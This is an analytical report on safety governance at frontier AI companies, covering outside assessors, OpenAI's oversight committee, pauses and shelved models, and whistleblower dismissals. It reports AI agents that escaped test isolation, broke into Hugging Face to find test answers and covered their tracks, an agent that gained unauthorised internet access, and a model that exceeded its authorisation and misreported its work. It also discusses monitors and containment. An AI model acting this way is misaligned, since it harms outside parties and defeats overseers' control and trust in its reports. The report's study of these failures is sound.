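Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings and may redact only narrowly defined kinds of information. These terms are clearly better than those of the November assessment, which was done under a separate, earlier arrangement between Anthropic and METR.

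Assessors in the first tier are in a much weaker position. If Anthropic can refuse permission to publish and SecureBio publishes nothing, readers will not know whether SecureBio found nothing or found something embarrassing. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review, which gives SecureBio another reason to please the company.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily access may well be similar, but Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires assessors to be independent, for instance by not owning its shares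 or taking its funding. Those conditions remove the financial conflict, but the assessor still depends on the company for access.

Even a well-placed assessor relies on what employees are willing to say. Staff sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers, but they may censor themselves if a manager is listening. METR has therefore asked companies to allow private interviews.

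### Checking a company with its own model

AI companies produce more records than people can read. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared message board. To read them all, each of the three investigators would have had to read almost 3,900 messages a day, even if all three had been there on each of the six days. Assessors in this position need an AI model to search the records. If the records are too sensitive to leave the company, the only model available may be one the company built.

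Anthropic had a Claude model review a draft of the company's August risk report. It gave the model access to internal chats, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a statement of the model's conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A review like this may catch unintentional omissions quickly. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its instructions and decided which files it could open. Relying on a Claude model to judge whether Claude models behave deceptively is also close to circular.

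Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see directly. That would make the problem worse, because nobody outside the company could compare the summary with the original.

Where assessors can see the originals, they can check the model's work by reading a random sample of the records it called harmless. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, then by the same 3/*N* rule that applies to accident-free miles, up to about 1 per cent of the records called harmless could still be troubling, or roughly 700 messages out of 70,000. Assessors could also plant examples of misconduct in the records and count how many the model finds. This would measure how well it detects only the kinds of misconduct they had thought of.

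## How much authority do safety functions have inside frontier AI companies?

An outside assessor can warn that a model is dangerous, but someone inside the company has to hold it back. At OpenAI, safety staff advise, executives decide, and a committee of the board can order a delay. The committee has formally asked for at least two delays, apparently without resistance. But OpenAI's longest pauses of 2026 came after its test agents broke into another company's systems. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

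### What twelve companies put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, based the criteria on practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

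| What they scored | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole framework | Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, median 18% |
| An executive in charge of risk | Anthropic 75%; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25%; the other eight 0% |
| Internal audit | Seven of the twelve 0% |
| A risk committee of the board | Only two above 25% |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among the eight companies that scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. In their frameworks, most of the twelve companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which would allow them all to lower their standards together.

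A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where it would score 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. Low scores on measuring risk are understandable, because nobody knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI, but companies can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without new scientific research.

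The scores have two weaknesses. The benchmark comes from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring, so the scores partly measure how far companies agree with SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' promises, which may be stronger or weaker than their practice. Boeing's safety management system, for example, was better on paper than in practice, while OpenAI's main safety framework omits its board committee's power to stop releases.

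### Who decides at OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company that develops OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

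| Who | Power over a model | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company | Recommends which safeguards a model needs | Executives can reject its recommendations |
| OpenAI's executives | Approve or reject the recommendations | The board committee oversees their decisions |
| Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Can require more safeguards or halt a release | Part-time members |

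The advisory group therefore has no stop authority of its own. It is in much the same position as Cruise's safety staff.

The committee's stronger power comes from a deal OpenAI made with California and Delaware in 2025. In return for 20 concessions, the states' attorneys general let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. One concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, calls this the most important concession, but points out that OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security".

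The best evidence that the committee uses its power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," Kolter said. He said the committee had also asked for more data before its final review on many other occasions, which had also delayed a model, and that nobody had pushed back.

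This is sworn testimony about delays that OpenAI had not advertised, so it deserves some weight. But the dates, models and reasons are not public. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept.

The committee is also less independent than it looks. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director who sat on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. OpenAI had agreed to name a second by late October 2026, a year after its restructuring. Meanwhile, it had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff to help with oversight. Part-time directors without staff have to rely largely on what executives choose to tell them.

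In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its published framework. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document. The company presents important changes to the board committee "for oversight" rather than for approval, and publishes its reasons for them within 30 days.

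Not For Private Gain describes the new framework as a weaker version of the old one. The new one, for example, makes testing by outside experts optional and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI (2026) anticipated such criticism when it published the new framework, writing that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI may intend to follow the stricter rules but risks fines mainly for breaking the weaker ones.

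### The Hugging Face incident as an organisational failure

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The test agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

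Reducing the safeguards was defensible for this test, but it left OpenAI depending on isolation and monitoring. The company has acknowledged that its monitors for the models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents that should have been isolated were communicating | Blocked the access, without understanding what it meant |
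| 27 June | Suspicious activity came from the cyber evaluation | Advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents' activity had crashed an internal server | Repaired the server |
| 7 July | | Resumed the cyber evaluations |

The leaders who dealt with the crashed server did not know what other staff had seen in May, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. Diane Vaughan would call this structural secrecy. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) also counts the May observation among several missed opportunities. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

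OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. The team may have noticed the activity before anyone connected it to Hugging Face, but the two accounts give quite different impressions of how well OpenAI was monitoring its models.

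Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called the incident a foreseeable failure of governance. That judgement is probably partly hindsight, since agents sending each other messages may not have looked alarming in May. The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse, because by then staff had connected suspicious behaviour to a particular test and considered stopping the test, but let it continue. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which sounds like normalisation of deviance, although one remark is weak evidence.

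Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the board committee had heard about the earlier escapes. Afterwards, OpenAI briefed the committee regularly and had it oversee the company's review. If the committee learned of the problem only in July, its power to halt a release would have been useless in June, because no release was being proposed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the incident to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe also happened during a test. A safety function needs authority over tests as well as releases to address this kind of risk.

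Companies other than OpenAI have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study published in May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. Executives at all four companies could therefore have read about these warning signs two months before the attack.

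### Did OpenAI dissolve its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

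OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Neither side disputes that OpenAI had given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

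This arrangement could work well. A biologist who works with the people building a model will probably hear about problems earlier, and David Woods wanted safety staff to be involved in this way. But Constantin argued that no single team now has an overview. This loss is worrying because, in the same month, separate teams at OpenAI had failed to connect what they knew. Jain could restore the overview if all the specialists really do answer to the head of safety. That depends largely on whether Jain or the managers of the existing teams decide the specialists' pay and priorities, which OpenAI has not made public.

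OpenAI was also losing experienced people. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the company's ethics chief, its chief futurist and the safety leader Johannes Heidecke had all recently left. The head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack. Such departures can weaken a safety function even if it keeps all its formal powers, because new leaders need time to learn which warnings matter and whom they can rely on.

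### The pauses of August and September

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in any research work where they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then had to clear each piece of work before it could restart. OpenAI later stopped *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August.

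These measures used substantial computing power and could delay work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said staff could not continue until their work met the new requirements, however long that took.

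OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and because it had determined on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at that level, so the pause was partly the result of the framework working as intended.

But OpenAI had never specified what those safeguards should be. It had planned to do so before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. Not For Private Gain concluded that the company was improvising its protections when it needed them. The framework required OpenAI to act, but staff had to work out how while an expensive training programme was on hold.

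OpenAI's monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it.

This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before Challenger's launch. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders could decide that suspicious activity did not require them to stop. Under the new rule, they would have to stop unless they could explain the activity.

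Soon after the rule was introduced, OpenAI handled an incident poorly. On 20 September an agent in a training run got limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the August rule applied to this run, the delay was five times the limit.

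More impressively, OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and decided not to resume training the model involved. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also built a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, without relying on each project to shut itself down. This fixes the failure of the automatic stop but not the confusion, because the 35 seconds start only after somebody gives the order.

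### A shelved model and the new safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain described a trade-off between laziness, where a model gives up too easily, and persistence, which may lead it to do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

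Holding the model back had a commercial cost. OpenAI's annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, but Anthropic's had grown from $9 billion to $47 billion by May, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI was losing ground to its main rival and hoped to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to release a finished model. The delay was fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

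OpenAI has not explained who made the decision, and outsiders can't tell whether the safety team blocked a release that executives wanted or the executives decided that another embarrassing incident would hurt them more than a delay. A few days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models had accessed public information on two US government websites, and executives from several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day.

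In November OpenAI described a more systematic approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which sets out three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. OpenAI also introduced safety cases and wrote that the new requirements slow its releases.

Safety cases could make it easier to stop a training run, as OpenAI's September pause shows. The safety case for that run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, the argument for continuing no longer held, and staff did not have to prove that the agent had done any harm.

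The September case also shows the weakness of the method, because a wrong assumption had already passed into the safety case. That month, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It is also unclear who must accept the argument. In the November post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Stelling and colleagues had criticised this sort of wording a year earlier. A safety review that the project's own managers can approve would add some discipline, but it would not be independent.

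### Anthropic's trust and its changed commitments

Anthropic relies more on who controls the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's shares. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else. Fortune described these terms in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

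This protects Anthropic from pressure by investors who want a quicker release, because they cannot outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. But the founders also want the company to succeed, so they can create pressure of their own. If they and the safety staff disagree about a model, the trust can help only indirectly, by electing directors willing to side with the safety staff, which is a slow way to stop a training run.

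Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to describe an executive risk officer in detail in its framework. On paper, its safety function therefore has a clearer place in the hierarchy than those of most rivals. But a risk officer's authority depends partly on having a rule to enforce, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Such commitments had been common, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements that companies' policies shared.

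A serious argument against promising to pause alone is that if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones may end up with the most capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down, which would avoid that problem. But a company can almost always find a rival that hasn't stopped. If its decision to stop depends on what rivals do, its safety staff have to win an argument about competition as well as one about danger.

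Anthropic disputes that it has become less careful. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed and that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Only weeks earlier, however, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Those incidents were less serious than OpenAI's and began when Anthropic accidentally left the models without proper isolation, but its guardrails had not prevented them.

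On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

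The number of signatures is weak evidence of what happens inside Anthropic, and people with such different views probably signed for different reasons. The complaint about the February decision is stronger, because anyone can compare the old commitment with the new one. But it does not prove that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, several of which had promised less.

### Which stops show real authority?

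A company can stop work because its safety function insists, or because its executives fear the consequences of carrying on. Either may make people safer, but executives who respond mainly to publicity will be less inclined to stop when nobody outside the company knows about the problem. Before OpenAI made its decisions, outsiders knew more about some of the problems than about others.

| What OpenAI held back | Who is known to have asked | What outsiders already knew |
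|---|---|---|
| Models delayed by the board committee | The committee | Nothing known |
| An unreleased model, withdrawn from use over safety concerns | Not public | OpenAI disclosed the problem itself on 20 July |
| Training and research work, July and August | Not public | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack |
| All work on the most capable models, September | Not public | OpenAI disclosed the problem itself |
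| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public; the head of safety explained it | Earlier incidents had made the company's safety record a public issue |

The August pause was costly, but it is the weakest evidence of internal authority. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other AI executives were publicly demanding details of the attack by late July, and continuing as before would have been hard to defend. The 7 August finding about Astra gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down, so publicity was probably not the whole explanation.

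The September pause is better evidence. OpenAI's own monitoring detected the problem, the agent does not seem to have caused serious damage, and the company stopped far more than the run that had gone wrong. OpenAI was under close scrutiny by then, but it could probably have fixed the gap quietly and stopped only that run.

The committee's two formal requests are the clearest use of stop authority by a body outside management, but also the hardest to assess. If executives already doubted that the models were ready, the committee merely agreed with them, but if they had planned to launch the following week, the committee delayed a launch, which NASA's safety staff failed to do in 1986. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the committee used its power. The most useful detail would be what executives had wanted to do before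 the committee asked them to wait.

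## What happens to employees who raise the alarm?

When executives overrule a safety function, or never hear from it, an employee can still take a safety concern to the board, a regulator or the press. Most employees who report wrongdoing are probably not punished. Those who become publicly known fare much worse, and few who complain to the US government about retaliation win. An employer that dismisses someone for raising a concern usually gives another reason, which outsiders can seldom check.

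### How common is retaliation?

In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects civil servants from unfair treatment, surveyed more than 40,000 federal employees. Of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed that others knew they had, about a third said they experienced threats or reprisals afterward. The board found a similar share in 1992. Employees decided what counted as a reprisal. Civil servants are also harder to dismiss than engineers at Boeing or OpenAI.

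In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found a much higher rate: 82 per cent of employees who had exposed a fraud and whose names were public said they had lost their job, quit under duress or seen their duties change significantly. The figure is based on fewer than 40 people.

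Much of the gap between a third and 82 per cent probably comes from who gets counted. An engineer whose manager fixes the fault has no reason to call a reporter, and some people go public only because their employer has already punished them, so the average risk of punishment is lower than famous cases suggest. But every count leaves out people who were too frightened to report anything, as some of Boeing's unit members may have been in 2016.

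American aviation workers who suffer retaliation can complain to the Labor Department under a law known as AIR21. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. Adding up six years of OSHA statistics gives these results:

| Outcome, fiscal years 2018 to 2023 | AIR21 complaints | Share | Share under all the whistleblower laws OSHA enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 13 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
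| Settled | 81 | 16.7% | 24.0% |
| Dismissed | 330 | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| Withdrawn | 60 | 12.4% | 16.3% |
| Moved to court before a decision | 0 | 0% | 1.7% |

Employees got something from about one in five aviation complaints. In 2016 the share was nearly one in three, according to OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21*. A settlement is weak evidence of who was right, because both sides may settle just to avoid the cost of contesting the complaint.

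The low success rate could mean that most complaints are weak or that OSHA investigates them badly. There is some old evidence of bad investigations. Johnson's *‘We haven’t done a good job’* reported an estimate by the Labor Department's inspector general that 80 per cent of OSHA's 2009 investigations under three other whistleblower laws failed to meet at least one standard. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AIR21.

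Employees who win a retaliation case can still gain little from it. A trainee captain at the charter airline Nicholas Air reported safety concerns, and the Labor Department ruled that the company had retaliated. *Nicholas Air Loses Appeal in Whistleblower Case* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the dispute began in 2019 and that a federal court upheld the ruling only in September 2026. The back pay came to about $2,700.

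### Do insiders' reports uncover wrongdoing?

In the fraud study, employees detected about 17 per cent of the frauds, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the securities regulator. Employees did best in health care, where insiders who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers. The study covered only frauds that had been discovered, and a safety hazard may be harder to prove than false accounts. Still, people who work on a product every day learn things about it that an auditor would have to ask them.

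Insiders have exposed problems at AI companies too. In 2022 Microsoft tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. According to a letter to OpenAI from the lawmakers Warren and Trahan, Microsoft at first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee came forward and reporters asked questions.

Other warnings were accurate but changed nothing. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a congressional letter that cites the New York Times. Robbie Miller's emailed warning at Uber, five days before the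 fatal crash in Tempe, was similar. Accurate warnings are easy to find after an accident, but nobody has counted the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

### Boeing: ignored, partly confirmed, disciplined

Ed Pierson, a senior manager on the 737 production line in Renton, emailed the programme's general manager on 9 June 2018, more than four months before the Lion Air crash. He wrote that employees were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading them to cut corners, and asked Boeing to stop the line until it had caught up. He also said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. The two men met in July, but production continued. Pierson retired in August, then wrote to the chief executive in December and to the board in February 2019, before the second crash.

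Boeing said it had taken Pierson's concerns seriously, but called any link between them and the crashes completely unfounded. The evidence supports Boeing on the Lion Air crash, since the faulty sensor was a later replacement. The Ethiopian crash is less clear, because Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Design flaws in MCAS were central to both accidents in any case. But Pierson had described a factory where overstretched people skipped steps, and in 2023 workers at that factory closed a door plug without its bolts.

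Nobody seems to have punished Pierson. His managers listened and carried on, which a law against retaliation does nothing to prevent.

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, said workers there had lost track of defective parts and might have fitted some to aircraft. A 2017 FAA review partly confirmed this, finding that at least 53 such parts were missing, and the agency ordered Boeing to correct the problem. Barnett also said tests had shown that up to a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems might not work. Boeing replied that it had found some faulty oxygen bottles from a supplier and kept them out of its aircraft.

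Barnett left Boeing in 2017 and filed an AIR21 complaint alleging that managers had retaliated against him. Boeing denied it. The case had not reached a full hearing by March 2024, when he died during a week of giving evidence. The coroner found that he had died by suicide.

Two other quality employees said that Boeing disciplined them after they used Speak Up, its confidential reporting channel. Merle Meyers said he discovered in 2015 that scrapped parts, some corroded and painted red, were going back into aircraft. Boeing investigated and called the allegations unsubstantiated. In 2023 it reprimanded Meyers for defective work without explaining what was wrong with it, according to The Cinemaholic's *Merle Meyers*, which retells the account he gave in a Netflix documentary. The Cinemaholic's *Sam Mohawk* describes a similar complaint from Mohawk, a quality investigator who said that somebody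 had deleted his records of missing and substandard parts. He said managers responded to his reports by putting him through a disciplinary procedure for not listening to them.

Meyers and Mohawk may be right that they faced retaliation, but a documentary made to criticise Boeing is a one-sided source. The FAA's expert panel offers better support for the general complaint because it interviewed employees who had not sought publicity. It still found that retaliation was possible, though this doesn't prove that it happened to Meyers or Mohawk.

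### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April without signing and said the equity at stake was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he accepted the loss to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

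After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI removed the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them and that they could keep their equity.

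Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned that month. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power, but Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would keep increasing its safety work to match each new model and would accept release delays if necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company.

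Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI were left. He described the departures as individuals giving up, not a coordinated protest. Resigning allowed these people to speak more freely, but it took experienced critics out of the safety function.

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously. In the text VentureBeat reprinted, the signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their models than the public does, and that confidentiality agreements stop the people best placed to warn the public from doing so. They asked AI companies for four commitments.

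| What the signers asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of vested pay for making it | Had dropped its exit terms in May |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Pointed to its anonymous hotline, which is not a route to outside experts |
| Freedom to raise concerns with those bodies and the public, if trade secrets stay protected | Said it welcomed debate, and later published its policy on raising concerns |
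| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Made no known matching promise |

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other routes had failed. The signers limited it by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one existed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details of what OpenAI had done wrong. The lack of detail made their warning hard to evaluate, but the signers believed they could not legally disclose more.

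### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down while it works. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also helped investigate the attack, and had drafted a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang had campaigned for "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI research so that safety work could catch up.

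The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who was working on the METR investigation. The staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

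All three say that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and that nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

| Researcher | Reason given in the meeting, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Spoke too much to outside safety groups | Had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it |
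| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Repeatedly opened an executive's email | Had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened one message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI gives a different account. It said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It added that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to the full statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI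 had not approved Signal but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the rule that each researcher broke. The researchers have not shown that their advocacy caused the dismissals, and the permissions that Balesni describes are not public. The deleted messages might have settled part of the dispute, so the deletion feature that made OpenAI suspicious may also have destroyed evidence that would have cleared the researchers.

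Before going public, the three wrote to OpenAI's leadership, asking it to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to read models' reasoning, and explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, and employees who are afraid would be unlikely to confirm it in public.

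On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November, but no reply seems to have become public. They may soon be able to compel one, because Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

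### Protecting secrets or punishing critics?

OpenAI has to protect its secrets from spies. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. If a company could never dismiss a safety researcher for leaking, its secrets would be easy to steal.

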